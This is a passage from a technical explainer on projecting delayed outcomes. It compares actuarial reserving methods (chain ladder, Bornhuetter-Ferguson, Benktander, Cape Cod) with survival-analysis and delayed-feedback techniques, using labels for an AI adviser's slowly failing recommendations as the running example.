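At month 3 that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90, as before. Actuaries call the weight they give to a cohort's own experience, relative to outside information, "credibility." In this method the credibility equals F, so a cohort that is 20% developed gets a weight of 20%, and the prior gets no weight once the cohort is complete.

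Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method helps when early results are unusual. Suppose 30 failures appear in the first month, by chance, instead of 20. The chain ladder multiplies by 5 and projects 150, while Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method gives 30 + 80 × 0.8 = 94. The ten extra failures add 50 to the chain-ladder estimate but only 10 to the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate.

Which estimate is better depends on why the ten extra failures occurred. If every recommendation still has a 10% chance of failing, the remaining 970 should produce about 79 more failures, for a total of 109. The estimate of 94 is then 15 too low, and 150 is 41 too high. But if a new version of the model gives worse advice, with a true failure rate of 15%, then 30 is the expected number of failures in the first month and 150 is correct. A strong prior makes the trainer's estimate less sensitive to noise, but it also delays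 the discovery of a real change.

In insurance, the prior usually comes from pricing. In their example, Bornhuetter and Ferguson set the expected cost at 95% of premiums after commission. For 1971, this gives a prior of 7,600, with 2,994 still to come, compared with 2,763 under the chain ladder. Over the whole triangle, the reserve is 4,212, about 12% more than the chain ladder's 3,745.

They recommend the prior for lines of business with few claims, volatile results or little history, where a single large loss would otherwise distort the reserve. They suggest using it when in doubt, because the two methods should give similar answers in a stable line anyway. They also advise setting the prior high when the actuary can't estimate it well, since an insurer would rather set aside too much than too little. A trainer has less reason to do this, because a prior that is too pessimistic makes every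 new kind of advice look worse than the old kind.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method also works for cohorts too young to have any visible failures. In the earlier example, one kind of advice fails 10% of the time within three months, and the other fails 15% of the time after six months. At month 3, the worse kind has no visible failures and its share developed is zero, so the chain ladder would have to divide zero by zero. Bornhuetter and Ferguson's formula returns the prior instead. If older cohorts of the same advice had set that prior at 15%, the two kinds would be ranked correctly.

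This works only if the trainer tracks the two kinds of advice separately. Bornhuetter and Ferguson likewise recommend separate triangles for types of business that develop at different speeds, but warn against dividing the data so finely that each group has too few claims. A trainer will reach this limit sooner if its feedback is more specific.

The same formula applies when totals can fall as well as rise. In Friedland's injury data, reported claims reach 100.8% of their final value after eight years because adjusters' estimates turn out slightly too high. F is then 1.008, so the chain ladder scales the total down and the prior gets a small negative weight. Much larger reversals, such as an investment that doubles and then collapses, would make both methods unstable.

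### Benktander's method and the right amount of weight

If the visible failures suggest that the prior was too low, keeping it for the failures still to come seems to ignore that evidence. In 1976 the actuary Gunnar Benktander proposed applying the formula a second time, with the first answer as the new prior. At month 3 of the running example, the first answer is 90, so the second is 50 + 90 × 0.5 = 95.

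In *Credible Claims Reserves*, Mack (2000) reports that two other actuaries later independently reinvented the method. He shows that the second pass reduces the weight on the original prior from (1 − F) to (1 − F)². Further passes give 97.5, then 98.75, and eventually converge to the chain ladder's 100. The table shows the estimates for a cohort that develops as expected, with the same prior of 80.

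| Age in months | Failures visible | Chain ladder | Bornhuetter-Ferguson | Benktander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 84 | 87.2 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 6 | 80 | 100 | 96 | 99.2 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The chain ladder looks perfect here only because the cohort has no random variation. With 30 failures in the first month, Benktander's method projects a total of about 105 failures, compared with 150 for the chain ladder and 94 for the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method.

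Mack compares the three methods by their average squared error. All of them multiply the undeveloped share (1 − F) by some mixture of the chain-ladder projection and the prior:

still to come = (1 − F) × [c × chain ladder + (1 − c) × prior]

Bornhuetter and Ferguson set c to 0, the chain ladder sets it to 1, and Benktander sets it to F. Mack finds that the best value is c = F / (F + t), where t is a ratio of two variances. The numerator measures random variation in how quickly a cohort's cost becomes visible, and the denominator measures the remaining uncertainty about its final cost, including error in the prior. The prior should therefore get more weight when costs emerge erratically, because t is large, and the visible total should get more when costs emerge steadily but the final cost is very uncertain, because t is small.

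Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method therefore has a smaller error than the chain ladder when F is below t, and a larger one when F is above t. Mack knows of companies that switch methods when a cohort is half developed, which amounts to assuming that t is 0.5 for every line of business. He recommends estimating t each time.

Benktander's method has the smallest error of the three over a wide range. When F is 0.5, it is best for any t between about 0.17 and 1.5. In Mack's numerical example, the expected cost is 90% of premiums and half of that cost should be visible, but the visible claims are 55% of premiums.

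| Method | Still to come, % of premiums | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Chain ladder | 55.0 | 19.3 |
| Benktander | 50.0 | 17.3 |
| Best mixture | 50.9 | 17.2 |

The best mixture therefore barely improves on Benktander's simple rule. But all four standard errors are large, and they were calculated as if the actuary knew the true value of F.

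Under Mack's formula, the best weight in the running example depends on the cohort's size as well as its age. Suppose failures become visible independently of one another, and the expected total of 100 is uncertain by about 20, counting both real differences between cohorts and error in the prior. Then t is 100 / 20² = 0.25, and the best c at month 3 is 0.67. If the model gave 100 recommendations a month instead of 1,000, the expected total would be 10, uncertain by about 2. Then t would be 10 / 2² = 2.5, and the best c at month 3 would fall to 0.17. For these smaller cohorts, Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method would beat both alternatives at every age until the cohort closed.

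These results require a prior that is independent of the cohort's own claims. Mack notes that actuaries often adjust their prior as claims come in, and the formulas then probably no longer hold. An actuary who raises the prior after a bad first month and then adds the visible claims uses the same evidence twice.

### Estimating the prior from all the cohorts

Sometimes nobody has a trustworthy prior. Reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, may not know how the original insurer set its prices. Feldblum (2003), in *The Stanard-Bühlmann Reserving Procedure*, explains a solution by James Stanard and Hans Bühlmann, also known as the Cape Cod method. It estimates one expected rate from all the cohorts together:

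expected rate = total visible / total of (exposure × F)

Exposure is the amount of business that could produce claims. Insurers usually measure it by premiums, and in the running example it is the number of recommendations. Multiplying exposure by F counts only the part that has had time to produce visible results. The actuary multiplies the expected rate by each cohort's exposure to get a prior, then applies Bornhuetter and Ferguson's formula.

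Suppose the trainer has four cohorts of 1,000 recommendations each, aged twelve, six, three and one months, with 100, 80, 50 and 30 visible failures. The youngest again has ten more than expected. The developed exposure is 1,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 2,500 recommendations. Dividing the 260 total failures by this gives an expected rate of 10.4%, or a prior of 104 failures per cohort. The estimate for the youngest cohort is then 30 + 104 × 0.8, or about 113. The trainer didn't have to guess a prior, and the estimate is close to the 109 failures one should expect if the extra ten are due to chance.

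Feldblum's example shows the same stability on a larger scale. Ten accident years have $1,700 million in reported claims and $2,117.5 million in developed premiums, a rate of 80.3%. Applying that rate to the $817.5 million of premiums still to develop gives a reserve of about $656 million. The youngest year has $75 million in claims on $400 million of premiums and is 30% developed. If its claims were twice as high, the chain-ladder reserve for that year would double from $175 million to $350 million, but the Cape Cod reserve would rise only from about $225 million to $235 million.

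With premiums as the exposure, the method gives an expected rate of 82% for Bornhuetter and Ferguson's triangle, compared with the 95% they chose. Using 82% gives a reserve of about 3,630, slightly below the chain ladder's 3,745. Their higher figure of 4,212 came mostly from their cautious choice of 95%.

Gen Re, a reinsurer, likewise describes the Cape Cod method as suitable when no credible independent prior is available. But pooling the cohorts makes sense only if a unit of exposure has the same expected cost in each cohort. Feldblum therefore adjusts the premiums first. If prices rose by 10% between two years and nothing else changed, he multiplies the older premiums by 1.10. If the cost of claims rose by 10% while prices stayed the same, he divides the older premiums by 1.10. A trainer could make a similar correction for riskier clients by counting 1,000 recommendations as 1,200 if each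 carried 20% more risk.

A new version of the model is harder to correct for than a price increase. The insurer knows how much it raised its prices, but the trainer has to use the failures to find out how much better or worse the new advice is.

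## How well projections hold up, and how they are made for single cases

Insurers can test these reserving methods on cohorts that have since closed, by hiding the data from later years and comparing the projection with what the claims cost.

### Tests on closed cohorts

Richman and Wüthrich ran this test on 66,639 accident insurance claims and 21,991 liability claims. Each dataset covers five accident years and follows every claim for five years. They gave the chain ladder only the part of each triangle that an insurer would have had at the end of the fifth year.

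| | Accident | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost still to come | 24,212 | 15,730 |
| Chain-ladder projection | 23,064 | 11,526 |
| Shortfall | 1,148 | 4,204 |
| Mack's standard error | 1,663 | 1,977 |
| Shortfall as a share of the standard error | 69% | 213% |

The accident reserve was less than 5% too low, which is well within the expected error. The liability reserve was 27% too low, a miss of more than two standard errors, which is usually enough to reject a model. But two claims that became very expensive late account for 1,874 of that shortfall. Without them, the shortfall would be 1.18 standard errors, so the evidence against the chain ladder here depends heavily on two claims out of nearly 22,000.

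*Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models* (Meyers, 2019) reports a larger test. Meyers took 200 triangles from American insurers' 1997 accounts, 50 for each of four types of insurance, and looked up the final costs in later accounts. For each triangle, he calculated the percentile at which the actual cost fell in the range that Mack's method predicted. If the predicted ranges are right, the 200 percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

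For triangles of payments plus adjusters' estimates, too many results fell near the two ends of the predicted ranges, so the ranges were too narrow. For triangles of payments alone, too many fell near the low end, so the projections were generally too high. The largest gap from an even spread was 15.4 percentage points in the first test and 23.1 in the second. Chance would produce a gap above 9.6 only about one time in twenty. Meyers had selected insurers whose premiums were fairly steady, which should have made the test easier.

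Grove and Marais likewise found that the chain ladder tends to project too much. In their 362 datasets, its projections of final cost were on average 3.4% too high when based on payments, and 9.7% too high when based on payments plus estimates. But the payment projections were too high in only 191 datasets, and the typical error for a cohort ranged from about 8% in private car insurance to 55% in product liability. For medical malpractice, payment projections were 16% too low, although there were only eight such datasets. Because the errors went in both directions, a trainer could not fix the projections by subtracting a standard percentage.

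### Why projections fail

One common cause is a change in how quickly results appear. Suppose the advice in the running example is as good as before, so a cohort still has 100 failures, but clients report them sooner and 60 are visible at month 3 instead of 50. The old development factor of 2 then projects 120 failures. If clients report more slowly and only 40 are visible, it projects 80.

Meyers found that settlement had sped up at many of his 200 insurers, which would explain why projections from payments were too high. He took a model with a separate effect for each cohort and each age, and added one parameter for a change in settlement speed. The gap from an even spread fell from 25.5 percentage points to 3.1. This is strong evidence that the correction helps across the group, but it can still make the estimate worse for an individual insurer. For one insurer whose final cost was 40,000,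 the estimate was 40,121 without the correction and 37,597 with it.

Inflation raises the cost of every open cohort in the same calendar year. Steady inflation does little harm to projections, because past link ratios already include it. But suppose cohorts normally cost as much after their first year as during it, so the factor is 2. If a court ruling then raises all later payments by 20%, a cohort with 100 in first-year payments will cost 220, while the chain ladder still projects 200. Every other cohort at that age will have the same error, so combining cohorts won't cancel it out.

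A changed mix of cases can cause even larger errors. In the earlier example, one kind of advice fails 10% of the time, always within three months, and another fails 15% of the time, always after six months. If past cohorts had 500 of each, they had 50 failures by month 3 and 125 in the end, a factor of 2.5. A new cohort with 800 of the first kind and 200 of the second will have 80 failures by month 3. The chain ladder projects 200, but the true total is 80 + 30 = 110. If the new cohort has the opposite mix, the chain ladder projects 50 and the true total is 140.

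Actuaries often adjust their factors by hand for such changes. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (Marais and Grove, 2026) lists the usual methods, which include leaving out unusual link ratios, giving recent years more weight, and moving the whole pattern earlier or later. Actuaries can test some of these adjustments on past data, for example by hiding the latest years and checking which weighting would have predicted them best. They can't test an adjustment for a change that has yet to happen, so they have to rely on judgement. A trainer who has just released a new version of a model has to do the same.

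A model that fits the available data better can still predict later results worse. Meyers compared a model that links the results of neighbouring cohorts with one that treats them as independent. The linked model did better for only 26 of the 200 insurers on the visible half of each triangle, but for 121 on the results that came in later.

### Adjusters' estimates as a second source

An insurer has its adjusters' estimates for open claims as well as the payments so far. For an AI adviser, the equivalent of an adjuster would be a human expert who reviews recommendations whose outcomes are not yet known and estimates how each will turn out.

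In *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving*, a follow-up to their first paper, Richman and Wüthrich (2026) predicted the final cost of each of the liability claims from whether it was still open and either the payments so far or the adjuster's estimate. The estimates gave better predictions for the three youngest cohorts. For the second youngest, the typical error per claim was 8.6 with estimates and 12.3 with payments. Payments gave better predictions for the oldest unfinished cohort, with an error of 2.6 compared with 4.8 for estimates, perhaps because adjusters had stopped updating their estimates for claims that were close to settlement.

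Estimates become misleading when adjusters change their standards. Suppose adjusters used to value new claims at $10,000 on average, and these claims ended up costing $15,000, so the development factor is 1.5. If a new manager tells the adjusters to include the full expected cost from the start, the average estimate rises to $15,000 and the chain ladder projects $22,500.

In 1977 the actuaries James Berquist and Richard Sherman proposed restating old estimates at today's standard before calculating any factors. The actuary starts with today's average estimate for open claims of a given age and works backwards using an assumed rate of claims inflation. If the average is $15,000 and inflation is 5%, the restated average for claims that were the same age a year ago is 15,000 / 1.05, or about $14,300. They proposed a similar adjustment to past payments for changes in settlement speed. If estimates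 have risen because claims really are getting worse, restating the old figures hides the increase.

The Munich chain ladder, which Gerhard Quarg and Thomas Mack published in 2004, combines payments and estimates, because separate projections can disagree widely, as they did for Friedland's injury claims. The actuary divides each cohort's payments by its payments plus estimates and compares the ratio with the average for that age. A low ratio suggests that payments will catch up, that the estimates will come down, or both. The actuary therefore raises the cohort's next payment factor and lowers its next factor for payments plus estimates, based on how past cohorts with unusual ratios developed. This usually brings the two projections closer together, but it can make the payment projection worse if the ratio is low only because adjusters have become more cautious.

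### Projecting single cases

A model trains on single cases, so the trainer needs a label for each one. Applying the development factor to each case gives absurd results. At month 3 of the running example, the factor is 2, so each of the 50 failed recommendations would count as two failures and each of the other 950 would count as none.

Another option is to predict one period ahead and repeat, but the model must then use its own predictions as inputs. Richman and Wüthrich give the example of a model trained on inputs that are always 0 or 1. In the second step it might receive 0.46, a value unlike any in its training data. The model would also have to predict every other input it needs, such as whether a claim will still be open next year.

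Richman and Wüthrich avoid both problems by predicting the final outcome directly, starting with the oldest unfinished cohort:

1. Fit a model on the closed cohorts that predicts each case's final outcome from what the insurer knew one period before the end.
2. Apply this model to the oldest unfinished cohort, which has now reached that age, and keep the predictions as labels.
3. Go back one period and fit a second model on what the insurer knew at that earlier age. Use actual outcomes as labels for the closed cohorts and the predictions from step 2 for the unfinished one.
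4. Apply the second model to the next younger cohort, add its predictions to the labels, and continue until the youngest cohort has predictions too.

Each model trains only on cases the insurer already knew about at the relevant age. Otherwise, the predictions for known claims would include the cost of claims that nobody has reported yet.

In the running example's closed cohort, 20 of the 920 recommendations that had not failed by month 6 failed later. In a six-month-old cohort, the 80 known failures therefore get a label of 1 and the other 920 recommendations get a label of 20/920, or about 0.022. The labels add up to 100, the correct total. The trainer then uses both cohorts to fit a model for three-month-old cases, which predicts a 5.3% chance of failure for a recommendation that has not yet failed.

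Predictions can serve as labels because of a general rule about averages. If Y is the final outcome, and X₃ and X₆ are what the trainer knows at months 3 and 6, then:

E[Y | X₃] = E[ E[Y | X₆] | X₃ ]

The best prediction at month 3 is the average of the best predictions the trainer will be able to make at month 6. The method therefore needs later predictions to be right on average and cohorts to develop in the same way.

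### Why the method matches the chain ladder on totals

If the models use only cohort totals, this method gives exactly the same projections as the chain ladder. A small triangle of visible failures shows why.

| Cohort | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 80 | |
| C | 60 | | |

The chain ladder has link ratios of (80 + 80) / (50 + 40) = 1.78 and 100 / 80 = 1.25, so it projects 60 × 1.78 × 1.25 = 133 failures for cohort C. The direct method first projects 80 × 1.25 = 100 for cohort B, then uses that as B's final total to calculate a single factor from month 3 to the end, (100 + 100) / (50 + 40) = 2.22. This also gives 60 × 2.22 = 133 for cohort C.

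The results match because B's projected total and A's actual total are both 1.25 times their month-6 totals. Adding B to the data therefore leaves the ratio between the month-6 and month-12 totals unchanged. Richman and Wüthrich prove the general theorem by repeating this argument for each earlier age.

After the paper was posted, a reader pointed out that Lorenz and Schmidt had already published a proof of the theorem in 1999. They repeated it in a 2016 handbook, where they called the approach "irrelevant in practice". That was reasonable for totals, since both methods give the same answer. For single cases, the direct method has the advantage that each factor can become a model that uses any details known about the case.

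### How errors spread between cohorts

Using predictions as labels means that an error in one cohort's projection can affect every younger cohort. Suppose the projection for cohort B is 110 instead of 100. The factor for cohort C becomes 210 / 90 = 2.33, and C's projection rises from 133 to 140. The error falls from 10% to 5% because C's factor also depends on A's actual total. The labels for A, B and C are then 5% too high in total, so the next cohort's projection will also be 5% too high.

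Neural networks can add a new error at each step, because the usual way of training them often leaves their average prediction slightly too high or too low. Richman and Wüthrich therefore apply a balance correction, multiplying all of a network's predictions by the total of its training labels divided by the total of its predictions for the same cases. If the labels add up to 200 and the predictions to 190, they raise every prediction by about 5%. This stops the network from adding its own overall bias, but it can't remove an error already in the labels.

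To see how much harm the predicted labels did, they retrained the accident networks on the true final costs, which a real insurer would not have. The estimated total was 377 too low with the true labels and 296 too low with the predicted ones, and the errors on single claims barely changed. The predicted labels did no visible harm, but this dataset was an easy test because the chain ladder also worked well on it.

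### Results for totals and single claims

The next table covers only claims the insurer already knew about. The networks also used details such as whether each claim was open and how late it was reported. For liability, they used the adjusters' estimates as well. The linear regressions, from the follow-up paper, used similar information. The last column shows the typical error per claim in the youngest cohort.

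| Dataset and method | Projected cost still to come | Error in the total | Typical error per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (actual: 19,735) | | | |
| Chain ladder | 18,959 | −3.9% | 8.24 |
| Neural network | 19,437 | −1.5% | 8.18 |
| Linear regression | 20,108 | +1.9% | 8.12 |
| Liability (actual: 11,494) | | | |
| Chain ladder | 8,601 | −25.2% | 14.90 |
| Neural network | 9,505 | −17.3% | 13.91 |
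| Linear regression | 8,950 | −22.1% | 13.87 |

Using claim details made the predicted totals more accurate, but single claims remained hard to predict. In the youngest cohort, the network reduced the typical error by less than 1% for accident claims and by about 7% for liability claims. In the oldest unfinished cohorts, it did worse than the chain ladder, with errors of 2.6 against 1.5 for accident claims and 4.5 against 2.7 for liability claims. Linear regression did about as well as the network overall and was much faster to fit.

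An accurate total can also hide worse predictions for single claims, because errors in opposite directions cancel. When Richman and Wüthrich removed the adjusters' estimates from the liability network, its predicted total rose from 9,505 to 9,839, which was closer to the true cost. But the typical error per claim in the youngest cohort also rose, from 13.9 to 14.3.

Most of the error on single claims seems to be due to chance. In the follow-up paper, Richman and Wüthrich refitted a linear regression to 1,000 random resamples of the accident claims. The typical error for the youngest cohort, about 8.1, varied by only about 0.08 across the resamples. More claims of the same kind would therefore barely reduce the error, though better information, such as medical reports, might reduce it more. Predicted labels for financial advice could likewise give an accurate failure rate for each kind of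 advice but show little about which recommendations will fail.

Claims that nobody has reported yet need a separate projection. The follow-up paper groups known claims by how late they were reported and applies the chain ladder to their predicted final costs. With unreported claims included, the error in the total reserve was 13% of Mack's standard error for accident insurance, down from 69%, and 164% for liability, down from 213%. A trainer needs this step if they have only a complaints file and not a list of every recommendation.

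### Reinforcement learning on open claims

Avanzi, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, trained a model to keep revising its estimate of a claim's remaining cost as the claim develops. In each period, the model receives information such as the claim's age, the payments so far and its own previous estimate, then multiplies that estimate by a factor. The researchers limited the size of each change, and often got the best results when the model could at most double or halve its estimate.

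The model receives a reward for accuracy when the claim settles and, before then, rewards for keeping its estimate of the claim's total cost stable. It can therefore learn from open claims, whereas training only on settled claims would overrepresent those that settle quickly. Temporal-difference learning updates the model after every period, using the model's own forecast of future rewards in place of those not yet received. Avanzi and colleagues note that this makes learning less erratic than waiting for settlement, but introduces bias.

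Rewarding stability can reward a model that is consistently wrong, because until a claim settles, a stable estimate shows only that it matches the model's earlier estimates. Like a strong prior, the reward also discourages a quick response to a real change.

The first versions of the model predicted totals that were much too low, because a few large claims make up much of the cost and the model had learned to be accurate on ordinary ones. The researchers countered this with importance weights, multipliers that make some training examples count more than others. In tests on simulated data, the final version was competitive with an ordinary neural network on single claims and did well on totals, especially for early-stage claims. Simulated data is a limited test because it includes changes in inflation or settlement speed only if the researchers build them in.

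## Treating unfinished cases as censored

For an unfinished case, survival analysts use only the fact that the event has not happened by the case's current age, and they don't fill in what happens later. If a recommendation has not failed after one month, that is weak evidence that it was good, because most bad recommendations have not failed by then either, but the evidence is strong after eleven months. A likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a statistical model, quantifies this difference.

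### Hazards and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

The survival function S(t) is the share of cases that have not had the event by age t. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens among those remaining cases. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) write it as h(t) = f(t) / S(t) in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, where f(t) is the density of event times. With monthly records, the hazard for a period is the number of events in it divided by the number of cases remaining at its start. In the running example, 20 of 1,000 recommendations fail in the first month, so the hazard is 2%. Of the other 980, 30 fail in months 2 and 3, so the hazard over those two months is 3.1%.

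The Kaplan-Meier estimate, from 1958, combines cases of different ages. For each period, the analyst takes every case still under observation, calculates the share that get through without the event, and multiplies the shares together. Here it is for four cohorts of 1,000 recommendations, aged twelve, six, three and one months:

| Months | Cases under observation | Failures | Share that get through | Survival so far |
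|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 80 | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| 2–3 | 2,940 | 90 | 0.969 | 0.95 |
| 4–6 | 1,900 | 60 | 0.968 | 0.92 |
| 7–12 | 920 | 20 | 0.978 | 0.90 |

The estimated failure rate is 10%, which is correct. Counting every case without a reported failure as a success would give 250 failures in 4,000 cases, or 6.25%. The last row depends on one cohort, so the end of the curve is the least certain.

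The estimate assumes that cases which drop out of observation have the same later risk as cases that stay. This is reasonable when a case drops out only because it is recent. The method also needs a list of the cases that have drawn no complaint so far. If only the complaints are recorded, the data are truncated. *A Machine Learning Approach Based on Survival Analysis for IBNR Frequencies* (Hiabu, Hofman and Pittarello, 2023) handles this by analysing the data in reversed time.

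### Cases that never have the event

Standard survival models assume that every case has the event eventually, but 900 of the 1,000 recommendations never fail. Cure models allow for this. They go back to a 1949 paper on cancer patients, and lenders and engineers now use them too. If p is the share of cases that will ever have the event, and F(a) is again the share developed, then:

S(a) = (1 − p) + p × (1 − F(a)) = 1 − p × F(a)

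*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) fits a cure model to data from 261 leukaemia patients in one arm of a trial. The event was death, relapse, or treatment that ended without remission. The last event came at 4.6 years, and the survival curve then stayed level at 32.7% until follow-up ended at 7.3 years. The model estimated that 32% of patients were cured, but it can't identify which ones. When the same data were cut off at one year, the curve was still falling.

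### A likelihood for silent cases

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, applied the same idea to online advertising, where a customer may click an ad and buy the product (a "conversion") up to a month later. One part of his model predicts whether a click will ever lead to a conversion, and the other predicts how long the conversion will take.

In terms of the running example, a recommendation that failed after a delay d contributes p × f(d) to the likelihood, where f is now the density of delays among recommendations that eventually fail. A recommendation that is silent at age a could be one of two things. Either it will never fail, with probability 1 − p, or it will fail later, with probability p × (1 − F(a)). The two add up to 1 − pF(a). Training looks for the parameters that maximize the sum of the logarithms:

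log L = Σ over failures [log p + log f(d)] + Σ over silent cases log(1 − pF(a))

Both p and the delay can depend on the details of the case. Counting silence as success would replace the last term with log(1 − p), as if F were 1 at every age.

The same two possibilities give the chance that a silent case will still fail:

p(1 − F(a)) / (1 − pF(a))

At month 3 this is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.95, or 5.3%. The table's last column shows how much one silent case lowers the estimate of p, compared with a confirmed success, when p is 10%.

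| Age in months | Share developed | Chance of failing later | Pull compared with a confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.3% | 47% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2.2% | 78% |
| 12 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |

A trainer can use the chance of failing later as a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1. But calculating it requires p, which the trainer is trying to estimate. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm solves this by calculating soft labels from the current estimates, refitting both parts of the model to those labels, and repeating until the estimates settle.

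Suppose the trainer knows that F(3) is 0.5 and starts with the visible failure rate of 5%. Each of the 950 silent cases gets a soft label of 0.026, which adds 24 expected failures to the 50 visible ones and raises the estimate to 7.4%. The next two rounds give 8.7% and 9.3%, and the estimate converges to 10%. After training, the advertiser discards the delay model and keeps only the part that predicts conversion (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019, *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*).

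Chapelle's likelihood is slow to maximize because it can have several peaks. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) proposes a faster method. It fits an ordinary classifier that treats cases with no conversion so far as failures to convert, estimates the delays separately, and then finds the values of p for which pF(a) matches the classifier's output. The paper also lists the model's assumptions, including that p does not change over time, that no conversion is reversed, and that almost none happen after a fixed window. Drift violates the first assumption, and refunds violate the second.

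Gaikwad compared several treatments of silent cases on simulated data in which one class of label arrived six times as fast as the other. Discarding silent cases, or counting them as negative, left the classifier's error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best possible, even with 6,400 examples. Soft labels cut the excess error to almost zero. However, Gaikwad calculated them from the true delay distribution, which a trainer would have to estimate.

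### Rare failures and slow failures

Estimating the delay is the weak point of this approach. The share of cases with a visible failure at age a depends only on pF(a), the failure rate times the fraction of failures visible by that age, so early data can't distinguish rare failures from slow ones. At month 3, advice with a 10% failure rate and half its failures visible has 50 visible failures per 1,000 cases, as does advice with a 5% rate and all its failures visible, or a 25% rate and a fifth of them visible. If the failures also appear at the same pace during those three months, the likelihood is identical for all three.

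Assuming a formula for the delay makes it possible to estimate the final failure rate, but the estimate's apparent precision comes almost entirely from the formula rather than the data. Chapelle used an exponential distribution, in which the hazard among eventual failures is constant. With 20 failures in the first month and 50 by the third, only one exponential curve fits, and it gives a final failure rate of 11.3%, close to the true 10%. If the first month had 18 failures and the total by the third were still 50, the estimate would be 23.7%, and with 22 it would be 8.3%. With 16, the best fit is that every recommendation eventually fails. Chance alone would typically move the first month's count by three or four.

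Separating the two requires cases old enough to show the whole delay. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, estimate every parameter on a group with full follow-up, carry some of them over to the new group, and estimate only the rest from its short history. For example, if half of all failures in a fully observed cohort appeared by month 3, then a new cohort of 1,000 with 75 failures at month 3 should end with 150, a rate of 15%. As with the chain ladder, this works only if the timing of failures hasn't changed between cohorts.

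Strictly, follow-up is long enough when it lasts longer than the slowest event takes to occur. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a more practical check, in which the estimated share of eventual failures still to come, divided by the share of all cases that have shown no failure yet, must be below 0.05. This ratio was 0.006 for the leukaemia patients. With the running example's true values, it is 0.53 at month 3 and 0.22 at month 6, and it drops below 0.05 only when about 95% of failures are visible.

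Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, warn that judging by eye whether the curve has levelled off can lead analysts to overestimate the cured share. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also cite a study that fitted cure models to data from six cancer trials at an earlier and a later date. The early estimates of average survival could differ considerably from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

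### The shape of the delay

Even with enough follow-up, assuming the wrong formula for the delays can distort the estimates. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays in advertising differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard formula and change over time.

Yoshikawa and Imai therefore let the data determine the shape of the delay distribution. They place small bumps at regular intervals along the time axis and make the hazard a weighted sum of them. The weights depend on the advertisement and the user, so the distribution's shape can differ between clicks. They tested this on conversion records published by Criteo, an advertising company, with 50,000 training clicks in each of six periods.

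| Treatment of delay | Log loss, all campaigns | Log loss, recent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as no conversion | 0.357 | 0.282 |
| Exponential delay | 0.345 | 0.369 |
| Flexible delay | 0.344 | 0.258 |

Across all campaigns, the flexible model hardly improved on the exponential one and ranked clicks slightly worse. For recent campaigns, the exponential model did worse than a model that ignored the delay. The comparison is imperfect because the test labels also counted late conversions as no conversion, which favours predictions that are too low. Still, it shows that correcting for delay with a badly fitting model can be worse than not correcting at all. Flexibility also can't help at ages that no case has reached, because the model has no data to fit there.

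### Learning rate and timing from separate data

*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, predicts whether a click on an advertisement will lead to a conversion within 30 days. Kuaishou's system handles rate and timing by training on two streams of data.

One stream consists of recent clicks, each of which enters training once, by default an hour after it happens, with a label for whether it has converted yet. The model predicts this label as p × F(1 hour). Training adjusts only p and holds F fixed, because otherwise a change in either one could account for a lack of early conversions.

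The other stream carries conversions as they arrive, up to 30 days after the click. Each one shows how long a conversion took, and training uses it to adjust only F. But a simple count of these delays is misleading when traffic changes. Suppose half of all conversions happen on the day of the click and half ten days later, and the number of clicks has doubled over those ten days. Two thirds of today's conversions will then be immediate, although the true share is half. TWICE corrects for this by adding up the conversions it predicted at the time from each past period's clicks. In this example, it predicted twice as many from today's clicks as from those ten days ago, so it estimates an even split.

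The correction works only if TWICE can compare many clicks with similar timing. It therefore predicts delays from ten broad characteristics, such as the advertiser's industry and the user's device, while p depends on everything known about the click.

On the Criteo data, Li, Sha and colleagues compared each method with a model that permanently labels a click as negative if no conversion follows within an hour, and with a model that gets the final labels immediately. TWICE closed 82% of the gap between these two models in ranking clicks, while Chapelle's model closed 17.5%. On Kuaishou's own data, the shares were 73% and 9%.

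In a live test, TWICE handled 10% of traffic for eight days. Revenue rose by 1.858% and conversions by 2.061% compared with Kuaishou's existing system, which already corrected for delay. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions improved from 0.961 to 0.990. The researchers calculated these results from final outcomes, after every click in the test had reached 30 days. Kuaishou then adopted TWICE for all traffic.

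This is strong evidence for the method where data are plentiful and delays last at most a month. An adviser model that gives 1,000 recommendations a month, with outcomes known only after a year, would have far fewer failures to learn the timing from. It would also depend more on the assumption that timing within each group stays the same.

### Weighting finished cases

A trainer can model the censoring instead of the delay. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting uses only cases with a known result and gives more weight to those that were less likely to remain under observation. *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025) sets out the procedure. The trainer chooses a horizon, here twelve months, and makes a Kaplan-Meier estimate G(t) of the chance that a case is still under observation at age t. Cases that are younger than the horizon and have no result yet get a weight of zero.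 The others get a weight of 1/G, taken at the age when their result became known. The trainer then fits an ordinary classifier to the weighted cases.

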